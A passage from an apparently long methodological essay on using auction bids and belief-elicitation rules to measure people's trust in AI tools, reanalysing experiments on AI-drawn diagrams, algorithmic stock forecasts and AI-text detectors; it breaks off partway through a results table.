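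One remedy is to have participants earn the money first, as Hanaki and colleagues did in their study of stock forecasts. Earned money probably feels less like a windfall. But the auction results concern how much cash people held, not how they got it, so they are weak evidence that earning the money would change their bids.

A bidder who adds 5 cents because she is curious to see what the AI will draw isn't making a mistake, but it would be wrong to read her whole bid as trust. A researcher could remove the effect of curiosity by showing everyone the drawing, whether or not they bought the attempt, so that buyers paid only for the chance of a reward. The researcher could also measure how much a participant enjoys gambling by having her bid on a plain lottery with the same odds.

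### Bids that nobody carries out

People may exaggerate their willingness to pay when no trade will follow, either to please the researcher or because imaginary money is easy to spend. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, a meta-analysis, found that hypothetical willingness to pay was on average 21% higher than real willingness to pay. A hypothetical bid of $12.10 would correspond to a real one of about $10. The difference was larger for expensive products, for specialty goods, and when the same people gave both kinds of answer. A subscription to an unfamiliar AI system may well resemble a specialty good more than a bar of chocolate, so 21% could be too small a correction.

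Drichoutis and colleagues found no such bias. Errors averaged 55% of the card's value among participants who knew that their answers would not affect their pay, and 51% among those who were certain to be paid for their choices, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that real money does little to reduce confusion about the rule. But people have little reason to exaggerate the value of a card with its price written on it, so the experiment doesn't show that they are honest about how much they would like a premium chatbot.

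If a bidder knows that nothing will happen after the draw, she has no reason to bid her true value, because bids of $1 and $14 leave her equally well off. Calling the task a BDM auction, as *Artificial Aesthetics* does, doesn't change this.

Researchers don't have to carry out every trade. Drichoutis and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which some participants had only a 10% or 1% chance that their choice would count. Their bids were statistically indistinguishable from those of people whose choices always counted, and lower than purely hypothetical bids. An AI study might therefore need to supply a subscription to only one successful bidder in ten, provided participants know and believe the odds.

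### Wrong levels, right order

The best reason to use a method that most people get wrong is that their bids can still put things in the right order. In Späth's experiment, people who held an object worth 60 units asked for 73 on average, and those with one worth 30 asked for 54. Both groups asked too much, but the difference between them was large, at 1.11 standard deviations. Späth calculated that a sample of 40 would have been enough to detect it reliably.

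Bids also change with the quantity on offer. *Value Elicitation using BDM and a Discrete Choice Mechanism* compared the random-price rule with a method based on choices between options and found that valuations changed with quantity only under the random-price rule.

Bids show the size of a difference in value less reliably than its direction. Späth's objects differed by 30 units in value but only 19 in average asking price. The two cards that Drichoutis and colleagues used differed by $2 in value, but their average asking prices differed by only about $1.25, whichever limit applied. In both experiments, misbidding hid more than a third of the true difference. If differences between bids for AI tools shrink by the same proportion, an 8-cent difference in value would show up as about 5 cents, and a small one might go undetected. A study that finds no difference in bids is therefore weaker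 evidence than one that finds a difference.

### Which remedies work

Practice helps a little. When Cason and Plott's students priced a second card after seeing the result of the first, the share who missed the best price by more than five cents fell from 83% to 69%. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler had earlier reported that careful procedures, including training and practice rounds, could remove the gap between buying and selling prices. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, could not replicate this.

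Mandatory quizzes have a poor record of preventing misbids. Horlick and colleagues required correct answers to 11 questions about the rule and its payoffs, and the range of prices still had the large effects shown above. They note that people who can retry may pass by trial and error, so the researchers also count wrong attempts. In Späth's study, people who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to name the best price, but this may be because careful people read more slowly.

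The most encouraging result for price lists comes from Zurich, where 70% chose correctly. That figure counts errors of up to half a franc as correct, but this explains little of the result, since allowing Cason and Plott's students an error of 50 cents raises their success rate only to 23%. But the Zurich students also saw their earnings beside each price and had to calculate them, and their card was worth several times as much as Cason and Plott's. Drichoutis and colleagues cite other research in which simpler formats led to about as much misbidding as the usual one. The table of earnings may therefore have helped more than the list did. Freeman and Mayraz found that lists can encourage risk-taking, which could also affect bids for an AI attempt that may fail.

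Switching to a second-price auction improved accuracy more clearly. Drichoutis and colleagues put sellers in groups of four, where the person with the lowest asking price sold her card at the second-lowest price. About 43% of asking prices were within a tenth of the card's value, compared with 31% under the random-price rule. The card values differed slightly between the two experiments, which may explain part of the improvement. The auction was also hard to organise online. Computer players filled any group that was still incomplete after three and a half minutes, which affected about a third of participants.

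### Reading a study of AI

Since no remedy reliably makes bids match what people think something is worth, an average bid of 30 cents is poor evidence that people value an AI's attempt at 30 cents. Comparing bids between randomly assigned groups is safer. If both groups have the same bidding range, instructions and endowment, they should misbid in similar ways, so a difference in their average bids probably reflects a difference in value.

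This fails if the treatment changes how people misbid. Suppose two groups both value an attempt at 30 cents, but one first reads a long explanation of how the AI works and pays less attention to the payment rule. In that group, 60% of people treat the bid as an opening offer and enter 15 cents, compared with 20% in the other group. If everyone else bids 30 cents, the average bid will be 21 cents in the group that read the explanation and 27 cents in the other. The explanation will seem to have reduced trust, although it only made more people misunderstand the payment rule.

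A researcher can check for this by having both groups also bid on a card worth 30 cents. If their bids for the card also differ by 6 cents, the explanation has probably changed how they bid and not their opinion of the AI. Späth recommends using items of known value to test whether participants understand the instructions, and mentions a related proposal by Rebecca Dizon-Ross and Seema Jayachandran to have people also bid on an unrelated benchmark good. This helps distinguish people who bid high on everything from those who bid high only on the AI.

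## Bidding on whether the AI will succeed

How much someone would pay for an AI-written poem depends partly on how much she likes poetry. A researcher can remove the effect of taste on the bid by selling an attempt at a task whose result is useless to the buyer, and paying her a fixed reward if the AI succeeds. Anthis and colleagues did this with their diagrams. Participants had no use for a flow chart with five boxes, so apart from curiosity, their only reason to buy an attempt was the chance of winning 50 cents.

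### From a belief to a bid

Let R be the reward, and let p be the buyer's belief about how likely the AI is to succeed, from 0 to 1. If she buys an attempt at price b, she ends up R − b better off when the AI succeeds and b worse off when it fails. Her average gain is

p(R − b) − (1 − p)b = pR − b.

A risk-neutral bidder, who cares only about her average earnings, will buy at any price up to pR. Under the random-price rule she should therefore bid b = pR, which is 30 cents for a 60% chance of 50 cents. A researcher can also infer her belief by dividing her bid by R, so a bid of 20 cents implies that she thinks the chance of success is 40%.

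Working backwards goes wrong if the buyer is cautious. Economists describe caution with a utility function u, which gives the satisfaction a person gets from each amount of money. For a cautious person, each extra cent adds a little less than the one before. Suppose she starts with an amount w. If she buys at price b, she ends up with w − b + R or w − b, and if she doesn't buy, she keeps w. The most she would pay is the b that makes buying and not buying equally attractive:

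p·u(w − b + R) + (1 − p)·u(w − b) = u(w).

When u(x) = x, this reduces to b = pR. If u is instead the logarithm, doubling her money always adds the same satisfaction. If she starts with 50 cents and p = 0.6, the two sides are then equal when b is about 23.6 cents. A researcher who assumed she was risk-neutral would conclude that she gives the AI a 47% chance of succeeding, when she gives it 60%.

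This depends heavily on what counts as w. If she thinks of the 50 cents as part of $1,000 in savings, the same utility function lowers her bid by less than a hundredth of a cent. This kind of caution matters in a small experiment only if people judge the gamble separately from the rest of their money. They may also weigh losses more heavily than gains. If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, the highest acceptable price is pR/(2 − p), which is 21 cents at p = 0.6.

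### Measuring the belief separately

The matching-probability method measures p without requiring the researcher to know how cautious anyone is. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, traces it to a 1981 paper by David Grether and credits Karni with the formal analysis in 2009. For a drawing tool, it would work like this:

1. The participant states the chance, r, that the tool will succeed at a particular diagram.
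2. The computer draws a number x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%.
3. If x is below r, she bets on the tool and receives 50 cents if it succeeds.
4. Otherwise, she gets a lottery ticket that has an x chance of paying 50 cents.

Say she believes the tool has a 60% chance but reports 80%. If x comes out at 70%, she bets on the tool and misses a lottery ticket that was more likely to pay. If she reports 40% and x is 50%, she gets the ticket when she would have preferred the bet. She bets on the tool with probability r, and the tickets she might receive run from r up to 1, so her overall chance of the prize is

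rp + ∫ᵣ¹ x dx = rp + (1 − r²)/2,

which is largest when r = p.

Caution doesn't affect her answer because she always ends up with either 50 cents or nothing, so only the chance of the 50 cents matters to her. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, point out that Karni had to assume only that people attach consistent probabilities to events and prefer a higher chance of the larger prize. Older payment rules need stronger assumptions. Under the quadratic scoring rule, people earn more money the closer their report was to what happened, and a cautious person can reduce the variation in her earnings by reporting a probability nearer 50% than the one she believes.

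*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used the matching-probability method with a $5 prize to measure people's confidence in their own answers. To measure trust in an AI, a researcher would only have to change the event from the participant being right to the AI being right. The researcher must be able to check the event before the study ends, which is easy for a diagram but hard for a ten-year forecast.

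Like the random-price rule, the method gives people little reason to think carefully. Misreporting by ten percentage points lowers the chance of winning the prize by half a percentage point, which is worth a quarter of a cent when the prize is 50 cents. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the method took participants more time and effort than simply stating a belief for no reward, and produced somewhat less accurate answers. Participants who reasoned well about probability did better with it.

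Changing how the method is presented may help. Healy recommends showing participants a list of 100 choices and asking where they would switch. The first choice is "$20 if the event happens, or a 1% chance of $20", and the chance rises to 100% by the end of the list. Healy cites an experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith in which this list produced more accurate beliefs than describing a random draw. Karni also proposed a clock version, in which the lottery's chance rises until the participant prefers the lottery. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* found the clock more accurate when some participants did not understand their incentives.

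People may also dislike unknown odds. Someone who thinks the tool has about a 60% chance of succeeding might see a lottery ticket with a known 55% chance as equally good, and so report 55%. This is an error if the researcher wants to measure her belief. But reluctance to depend on a system because its reliability is unknown seems close to what many people mean by distrust, so a researcher studying trust may not want to remove this effect.

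Running both methods would separate low expectations from other reasons for a low bid. Suppose Ana and Ben each bid 25 cents for an attempt that pays 50 cents if the AI succeeds. Ana reports a 50% chance of success, so her bid matches what she thinks the attempt is worth on average. Ben reports 80%, which makes the attempt worth 40 cents on average, so his bid is 15 cents too low to match his estimate. The researcher could then have Ben bid on a plain lottery with an 80% chance of 50 cents. If he bids 25 cents again, he is cautious about all gambles or has misunderstood the rule, and his low bid for the attempt is no sign of distrust in AI. If he bids nearly 40 cents, something about buying the attempt must have put him off.

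A lottery bid in the same format as the AI bid is a safer way to correct for Ben's caution than a standard risk test, and it should share some of the AI bid's misbidding. A standard test would save time because Ben would take it only once. A well-known one by Holt and Susan Laury has ten choices between a safer gamble ($2 or $1.60) and a riskier one ($3.85 or $0.10), with the chance of the larger prize rising from 10% to 100%. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier gamble at 50%, and a cautious person switches later. But such tests disagree with each other. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* compared four widely used tasks in 198 people and found that a person's results agreed in fewer than half of the comparisons between tasks. Simulated participants who picked at random from the real participants' choices were about as inconsistent.

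*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a registered experiment on counting objects in pictures, measures both beliefs about the AI's accuracy and random-price bids for access to it. But it pays participants for their stated beliefs with a quadratic scoring rule, so a cautious participant might understate her confidence in an accurate AI. If caution also led her to bid too little for it, the two measures would appear to confirm each other.

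### The diagram experiment

Anthis and colleagues studied how people react to AI systems that fail at things humans find easy but succeed at things humans find hard, an uneven pattern of ability that researchers call a jagged frontier. The 577 participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment site, with quotas for age, gender and race.

In each of the ten demonstrations, participants saw a sketch, a hypothetical person's prompt describing it, and the diagram that the tool produced. The diagrams had three to seven boxes. Half were simple chains, and half had one complication, such as a fork. Each participant was randomly assigned to see one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, which made six groups of about 96 people. The demonstrations ran roughly from simplest to most complex or the reverse, which made the pattern easier to notice. At the end,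 participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

They then bid on attempts at eight new diagrams in random order. Two were easier, four were of medium difficulty and two were harder. Before each bid, they estimated how many tries they would need to get the diagram right. Anyone who bought an attempt had to write the prompt. Participants did not find out whether their prompts had worked until the end, so early luck could not influence later bids. The interface capped bids below 50 cents, because nobody can profit by paying 50 cents for a chance to win 50 cents. Everyone completed a short tutorial and nobody reported being confused afterwards, though people who misunderstand a payment rule often don't realise it.

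The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers tested four hypotheses they had registered before collecting the data, using a model that accounted for multiple bids from each person, earlier attitudes to AI and demographics. In the table, "easy" and "hard" describe the diagrams on which the tool failed.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Difference in bids (standard error) | t | p | Supported? |
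|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher bids after one failure than after three | $0.03 ($0.01) | 2.36 | 0.009 | Yes |
| 1 | Higher bids after three failures than after five | $0.02 ($0.01) | 1.92 | 0.028 | Yes |
| 2 | Higher bids after hard failures than after easy ones | $0.01 ($0.01) | 0.99 | 0.161 | No |
| 3 | Difficulty matters more after several failures than after one | −$0.01 ($0.03) | −0.62 | 0.733 | No |
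| 4a | Bids after three easy failures exceed bids after five hard ones by less than $0.05 | −$0.02 ($0.02) | −2.14 | 0.016 | Yes |
| 4b | Bids after one easy failure exceed bids after three hard ones by less than $0.05 | $0.02 ($0.02) | −1.64 | 0.050 | No |

These p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is reasonable for a prediction registered in advance, but the evidence for the step from three failures to five is not very strong. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

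The fourth hypothesis was that failing on easy diagrams is at least as bad as failing on two additional hard ones. If so, someone who saw three easy failures should bid no more than someone who saw five hard ones. To test this, the researchers checked whether the difference in bids was smaller than 5 cents, a margin they based on pilot data and on how large a difference they thought would matter in practice.

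The trouble is that two additional failures lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. Even if difficulty made no difference at all, people who saw three failures would bid just 2 or 3 cents more than people who saw five, which is already within the margin. The support for 4a therefore tells us little about whether easy failures are especially damaging. (The figures for 4a also don't quite fit together, since a difference of −2 cents with a standard error of 2 cents should give a t of about −3.5. The prediction would pass with either value.)

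The result for the second hypothesis also leaves open the possibility that difficulty matters. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 cent in the unexpected direction to 3 cents in the expected one. Two extra failures lowered bids by 3 cents, so easy failures could be considerably more damaging than hard ones without the experiment detecting it.

In an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, difficulty did affect bids in one group, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Those who saw five hard failures bid significantly more than those who saw five easy ones. The gap was roughly 10 cents, calculated from the reported t of 5.27 and standard error of 2 cents. After five easy failures, people in this group also bid 9 cents less than people who follow AI content at least weekly. Both differences remained significant after the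 researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

There is still reason to doubt the exploratory result. Dividing 9 cents by the reported t of 6.74 gives a standard error of about 1.3 cents. The main comparison, between everyone who saw one failure and everyone who saw three, has roughly the same standard error, even though it involved about 385 people and the exploratory one involved only some of the 96 or so in a single group. A standard error this small could arise if the test treated each person's eight bids as if they came from eight people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

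### Why the bids moved so little

The demonstrations showed success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. Multiplying these by the 50-cent reward gives risk-neutral benchmarks of 45, 35 and 25 cents. Anthis and colleagues do not compare the bids with these benchmarks. The benchmark falls by 20 cents between one failure and five, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents, about 30% as much. If participants were risk-neutral, their average bids would imply that they expected the AI to succeed 54%, 48% and 42% of the time.

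Caution, the obvious explanation, fits the bids badly. The table shows the bids that the utility formula predicts for people who start with 50 cents and believe the success rate they saw. "Mild caution" uses the logarithm again. "Strong caution" uses a more sharply curved function, chosen to match the actual bid at 90%.

| Success rate shown | Risk-neutral bid | Mild caution | Strong caution | Own prompts work 60% of the time | Actual bid |
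|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.45 | $0.40 | $0.27 | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| 70% | $0.35 | $0.28 | $0.17 | $0.21 | $0.24 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.19 | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.21 |

A person cautious enough to bid only 27 cents at a 90% chance should bid about 10 cents at 50%, but participants bid twice that. Caution lowers bids without bringing them closer together, so something else must have made participants respond so weakly to the tool's record.

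Participants' doubt about their own prompts is a more promising explanation. Someone else had written the prompts in the demonstrations, but a participant who bought an attempt had to write her own. She might have thought that the tool was excellent but that she would describe the diagram badly. The researchers evidently anticipated this, because the question about difficulty included the answer that the tool could draw the diagram but the participant couldn't work out the prompt. If people expect their prompts to be good enough 60% of the time, every benchmark shrinks to 60% of its original value. As the table shows, this also brings the bids closer together, but not by enough.

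Writing a prompt takes time as well. If a participant values the half minute she spends typing at 10 cents, she should bid 10 cents less, however much she trusts the tool. A researcher could remove both problems by selling attempts that use prompts someone else has written.

Participants may also have learned less from the demonstrations than the benchmark assumes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each of ten rounds per task, they saw the correct answer and stated how likely they thought the assistant was to be right next time. They changed their beliefs in the right direction but by only about half as much as they should have, given how firmly they held their initial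 beliefs.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, sets the standard for how much people should learn. Someone who follows it perfectly combines the success rate she has seen with what she already believed. Suppose a participant arrives thinking that the tool succeeds half the time, and is as sure of this as if she had already watched ten attempts and seen five succeed. After nine successes in ten demonstrations, she should believe 14/20, or 70%. After five successes, she should stay at 50%. A 40-point difference in the tool's record should therefore change her belief by only 20 percentage points. AI users often have some earlier experience to draw on. Biswas and colleagues found that people even carry beliefs from one task to an unrelated one. Ending a task 10 points more optimistic about the assistant made people 3 to 4 points more optimistic at the start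 of the next.

Some other evidence suggests stronger reactions. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes a survey with nearly 19,000 responses across 79 tasks, in which people were more likely to revise their beliefs about a language model after a wrong answer than after a right one. In Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, participants saw records of eight stock predictions and decided whether to count on the next one being right. They were 56 percentage points more likely to count on an AI when most of its predictions had been right than when most had been wrong. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 points for dice. Past dice rolls were informative too, because each roll had to beat the same unknown target.

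These results challenge weak learning less than they seem to. People can be more likely to change their minds without changing them by more. Someone whose estimate of the AI's chance of success rises from 45% to 55% may start counting on the AI, though her bid for a 50-cent reward would rise by only 5 cents. The 10-cent predictions during the diagram demonstrations have the same limitation, because they show only whether a participant thought success was more likely than failure.

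Finally, misbidding probably explains some of the weak response, since bids tend to drift towards the middle of the range, which was about 25 cents here. All three averages fall within 4 cents of that. In the tests with items of known value, people's asking prices differed by about five eighths of the true difference.

Weak learning and misbidding together could explain most of these results. Suppose participants began by expecting success half the time and moved halfway towards the rate they saw. Their beliefs would be 70%, 60% and 50%, worth 35, 30 and 25 cents. If misbidding then shrank each value's distance from 25 cents to five eighths of what it was, the average bids would be about 31, 28 and 25 cents. The actual bids were each 4 cents lower, which slight caution or the effort of writing a prompt could account for. The close fit is partly luck, because the five-eighths figure comes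 from people selling cards and other objects, and nobody measured what participants believed before the demonstrations. But if the account is even roughly right, participants who bid an average of 27 cents after seeing nine successes in ten were considerably more confident in the tool than the 54% their bids imply when taken literally.

Bids also varied much more between individuals than between groups. When planning the study, the researchers equated 5 cents with 0.3 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 cents. Seeing four more failures moved the average bid by about a third of that.

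### Failures on easy diagrams

Before and after the experiment, participants also rated how useful they expected AI to be, using four statements about matters such as productivity. Failures on easy tasks lowered these ratings by 0.09 points more than failures on hard tasks did (standard error 0.05, t = 1.80, one-sided p = 0.036). Whether the tool failed on easy or hard tasks seemed to affect the survey ratings, but it did not significantly affect the bids.

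Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may think less of a tool that fails at easy things without becoming less willing to pay for it. In their account, willingness to rely on a tool depends on how well people expect it to perform and how clearly they can see what it can and can't do. Expectations matter mainly because people learn more quickly about a tool that behaves as they expect. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, but people rely on it because they know what it does. In the experiment, failures clustered at one end of the difficulty range in both conditions, so the pattern was about equally easy to see. The researchers propose testing this explanation by tying failures to something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by scattering them at random.

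This would also explain why people who follow little AI news reacted differently, if they really did, because they have less idea of what to expect. But there are simpler explanations for the gap between the survey and the bids. It could easily be chance, since the t-statistic was 1.80 for the survey and 0.99 for the bids, and even the survey result would miss the usual cutoff in a two-sided test. The questions also differed in scope, since the survey was about AI in general and the bid was for one tool drawing one diagram. Watching a tool fail to connect three boxes might make AI as a whole seem less impressive without changing anyone's estimate of how this tool would do on the next diagram, especially when a summary had just shown them its success rate.

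It is also doubtful that the bids should have differed at all. The researchers expected easy failures to make the tool seem unpredictable, and cautious participants to bid less as a result. But caution about money doesn't have this effect when the reward is all or nothing. One participant might be sure that the tool succeeds 70% of the time, while another thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. Both would see a 70% chance of winning the 50 cents, so if they are equally cautious they should bid the same. Uncertainty about the success rate would lower bids only among people who dislike unknown odds as such.

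Averaging bids over diagrams could also hide a real effect. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and someone who saw it fail on complex diagrams should do the reverse. Their average bids over all eight diagrams might still be identical.

Earlier research gave good reason to expect a difference. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found in laboratory experiments that people judge an AI as they would a human, taking failure at an easy task as a sign of poor overall ability. This can lead them to make poor decisions about whether to use it. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced people's trust in the AI and their later use of it when they looked less like what a person would have said than other, equally uninformative answers. Parents who see one odd answer have to guess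 what it means for the rest, whereas participants in the diagram experiment saw ten results and a percentage, which may have left them less to guess.

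## Bidding for AI advice

Someone who buys an attempt at a diagram gets only what the AI produces. Someone who buys advice still gives her own answer, and she could have given one without paying. She should therefore pay only for the improvement:

value of advice = expected score with the advice − expected score without it.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward R. A participant would be right with probability s on her own, and the AI is right with probability a. If she would follow the AI, its advice is worth R(a − s) to her. If s is higher than a and she would stick to her own answer, the advice is worth nothing.

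A bid for AI advice depends both on how much people trust the AI and on how confident they are in their own answers. Suppose Clara and Dev earn $1 for each quiz question they answer correctly, and both believe that an AI is right 80% of the time. Clara expects to be right half the time without help, so she should bid 30 cents for the AI's answer. Dev expects to be right 75% of the time, so he should bid 5 cents. Clara's bid is six times Dev's, although they trust the AI equally. If Dev expected to be right 85% of the time, he should bid nothing.

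People can also misjudge their own accuracy. The students who tried out the reasoning questions for Jones and colleagues overestimated their accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. By the formula, that error could lower a bid by 17 cents per dollar of reward, and a researcher might read the low bid as distrust.

The value of advice also depends on how well a person uses it. Suppose Dev knows the answers to half the questions and guesses between two options on the rest, so he is still right 75% of the time. If he keeps his own answers where he is certain and takes the AI's elsewhere, he will be right 90% of the time, as long as the AI is as accurate on the questions he finds hard as it is on the others. The advice is then worth 15 cents to him instead of 5.

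Moving only part of the way towards advice often improves a numerical estimate more than adopting the advice in full. If a share price turns out to be 105, a forecast of 100 was 4.8% too low and advice of 108 was 2.9% too high. Adopting the advice in full cuts the error by 1.9 percentage points, but moving halfway, to 104, cuts it by 3.8, so the same advice is worth twice as much to someone who moves halfway.

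### Stock forecasts from three sources

Hanaki and colleagues measured both what people would pay for advice and what it was worth. In their first experiment, 311 students at the University of Osaka saw charts of a year of prices for unnamed American stocks and forecast each stock's price 30 days ahead. A forecast earned 20 points minus one for each percentage point of error, with a minimum of zero. Students also bid for advice in points, so a student who bid 5 should have expected the advice to cut her error by 5 percentage points.

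Each student forecast ten stocks, made a single bid of between 0 and 10 points for advice on all ten, and then forecast the same stocks again. Students had 10 points to spend per stock, and the computer applied the random-price rule to each stock separately. The instructions explained that students could find their true limit by asking themselves whether they would buy at 0.1 points, then at 0.2, and so on until the answer became no.

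One group could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm trained on past share prices, another the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third the average forecast of 233 students at their own university. No participant knew about the other groups' advisers or had seen any adviser's record.

| | Algorithm | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
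| Share who bid zero | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| Average shift rate | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Change in score with advice | +0.07 | +0.94 | +1.21 |
| Change after paying for the advice | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |
| Break-even bid | 0 | 1.94 | 1.11 |

Students bid significantly less for other students' forecasts than for the algorithm's or the experts'. The difference between the algorithm and the experts was only marginally significant (p = 0.095). The ranking by usefulness was the reverse, since the algorithm's forecasts were the least accurate and hardly improved scores. Students who looked at a stock again without the algorithm's advice gained 0.5 points, more than students who bought the advice.

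The break-even bid is the highest bid at which buying the help does not, on average, lower the buyer's earnings. This standard is lenient because, under the random-price rule, a buyer pays on average about half of what she bid. If a forecast is worth 1 point to her, an honest bid would be 1, but she can bid almost 2 before she expects to lose money. The estimates from the experiment don't follow this pattern exactly, probably because people who bid different amounts also gained different amounts from the advice. But the average bid was more than twice the break-even bid even for the experts, and no positive bid for the algorithm's forecasts broke even.

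Even a perfect forecast would have added only about 7.5 points, since other students who later forecast the same set of stocks earned about 12.5 points each on the first ten without help. A bid of 5 for the algorithm therefore makes sense only if its advice would remove about two thirds of the error. Real advice could hardly do this, because share prices are so hard to predict. In one question that the researchers reproduce, the last price on the chart was 95.96, the algorithm forecast 97.03 and the experts forecast 96.43. A student who copied the last price would have scored within about a point of either.

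Hanaki and colleagues found no significant relationship, for any of the three sources, between how much students bid for advice and how much they relied on it once they had it, as measured by the shift rate. A student who has no idea where a price is heading might bid little because she doubts that anyone knows, yet follow whatever advice she gets. A confident student might pay for a second opinion and barely change her forecast. The test also leaves out students who bid too little to receive any advice.

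After seeing their results, students bid again for advice on ten more stocks. Those who had done better with the algorithm's help raised their bids by about 0.3 points for each point of improvement. Students who had bought more advice lowered their bids. They may have learned how little the advice helped, or their first bids may have been unusually high, which would have led them to buy more advice and probably to bid less the next time anyway. Students continued to overpay, and the order of the three sources stayed the same.

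### Earned money and more feedback

Students in the first experiment might have bid high because they were curious, because they were spending the researchers' money, or because the algorithm's description made it sound impressive. They had also received little feedback, and those who bid low had seen hardly any advice to learn from.

Hanaki and colleagues addressed these points in a second experiment with 201 students in February 2026. Students first earned their 10 points by dragging 20 on-screen sliders to the correct position. They then went through 20 stocks one at a time. For each stock, they forecast the price, rated their confidence in the forecast, said how its accuracy would compare with that of the advice, and bid for the advice. After each round, everyone saw the advice, the actual price and how many points they would have gained by following the advice, whether or not they had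 bought it. Half the students could buy an algorithm's forecasts and half could buy experts'. Within each half, some read the detailed descriptions from the first experiment and others only a brief label.

The descriptions did not raise bids. This is a little surprising for the algorithm, because the detailed description gave the period of the training data as 2000 to 2020. The charts came from 2008 to 2018, so an attentive student might have suspected that the training data included the answers.

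Bids were lower than in the first experiment. Among students who read the detailed descriptions, the average first bid was 3.03 for the algorithm, compared with 4.97 before, and 3.75 for the experts, compared with 4.21. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that the new design reduced the effects of curiosity and free money. That may be right, but they did not randomly assign students to the old and new designs. The two experiments used different students about two years apart, and the second group bid on one stock at a time, with no time limit.

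Curiosity is a doubtful explanation for the first bids. The steps listed in the instructions don't mention that everyone would see the advice afterwards, so students may not have expected to see it for free. Free money should have affected bids for both sources, but the average bid fell by 39% for the algorithm and only 11% for the experts. Students may also have bid less because they had just compared their own accuracy with the adviser's and so thought harder about whether they needed help.

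Students who were more confident in their own forecasts bid less for advice. Each step up the five-point confidence scale went with a bid about 0.3 points lower for the algorithm and 0.4 points lower for the experts. On the comparison questions, each step towards rating one's own forecast as more accurate than the advice went with a bid about 0.4 points lower for both. A student at the top of both scales would therefore bid roughly 3 points less than one at the bottom, which is as much as the average bid for the algorithm. Only part of this difference reflects self-confidence, because answers to the comparison questions also depend on what a student thinks of the adviser. But the confidence scale covered only the student's own forecast, and it had a clear effect by itself.

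Students' own forecasts earned about 2 points more in the second ten rounds than in the first, either because they had improved or because the later stocks were easier. The advice therefore helped less, and the algorithm's advice no longer improved scores significantly. Bids for the algorithm's advice also fell, but only by about 0.04 points a round, or 0.4 points between the two halves. Students continued to lose money on both kinds of advice. They bid more for the algorithm's advice after it had made their forecasts more accurate, but did not respond to whether the improvement had been worth the price, even though they were shown this every round.

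This time, students who bid more for the algorithm's advice also followed it more closely, but the link was close to zero for experts. For each extra point bid for the algorithm, the shift rate was 0.03 higher, or 0.06 higher after the researchers accounted for confidence and past results. A student who bid 6 would move about 10 to 20 percentage points further towards the algorithm's forecast than one who bid 3. Students also followed the experts more closely than the algorithm (shift rates of 0.71 to 0.77, against 0.59 to 0.62), although they bid similar amounts for the two. A researcher with only the bids would have concluded that students relied on both about equally.

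Ratings of an adviser can also differ from its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. If advice changes nobody's decision, its value under the formula is zero however much people trust it, though some might still pay for the reassurance.

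### Paying for an AI detector

Share prices are close to unpredictable, so students may have overpaid because they misunderstood stock markets, not because they trusted algorithms too much. *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) used a task in which good help is at least possible. In January 2025, 158 students at two Japanese universities read 22 short news articles and estimated what percentage of each an AI had written. Most of the articles began with text by a human journalist and ended with text from a language model. Some students read text from GPT-2, an early and clumsy model, and others read text from GPT-4o, which writes much more naturally.

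Students read each article for up to 30 seconds and gave an estimate. They then had two more minutes to revise it, either alone or with help they had paid for. In half the groups, the help was a chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to estimate the AI-written share of any article a student pasted in. In the other groups, it was an anonymous chat with another participant who was reading the same article.

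The pricing rule had to change because a chat takes two people. Students bid between 0 and 500 yen before each set of 11 articles, and the computer drew a random price for each student and article. If an odd number of students had bid enough, the computer excluded one of them at random. The same rule applied to the detector, though students needed no partner to use it. Honest bidding remains the best strategy because the size of a winning bid affects neither the price nor the chance of exclusion.

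Most of a student's bonus depended on one randomly chosen revised estimate. The bonus fell with the square of that estimate's error, so help was worth more to students who would otherwise be far off. A perfect detector would be worth 216 yen to a student who would otherwise be off by 30 percentage points, and 24 yen to one who would be off by 10.

| AI text from | Help on offer | Average bid before the task (yen) | Average bid after feedback (yen) | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | Average gain from buying help (yen) |
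|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Detector | 202 | 213 | 72.5% | 76.3% | −142 |
| GPT-2 | Peer | 87 | 76 | 72.1% | 75.9% | −115 |
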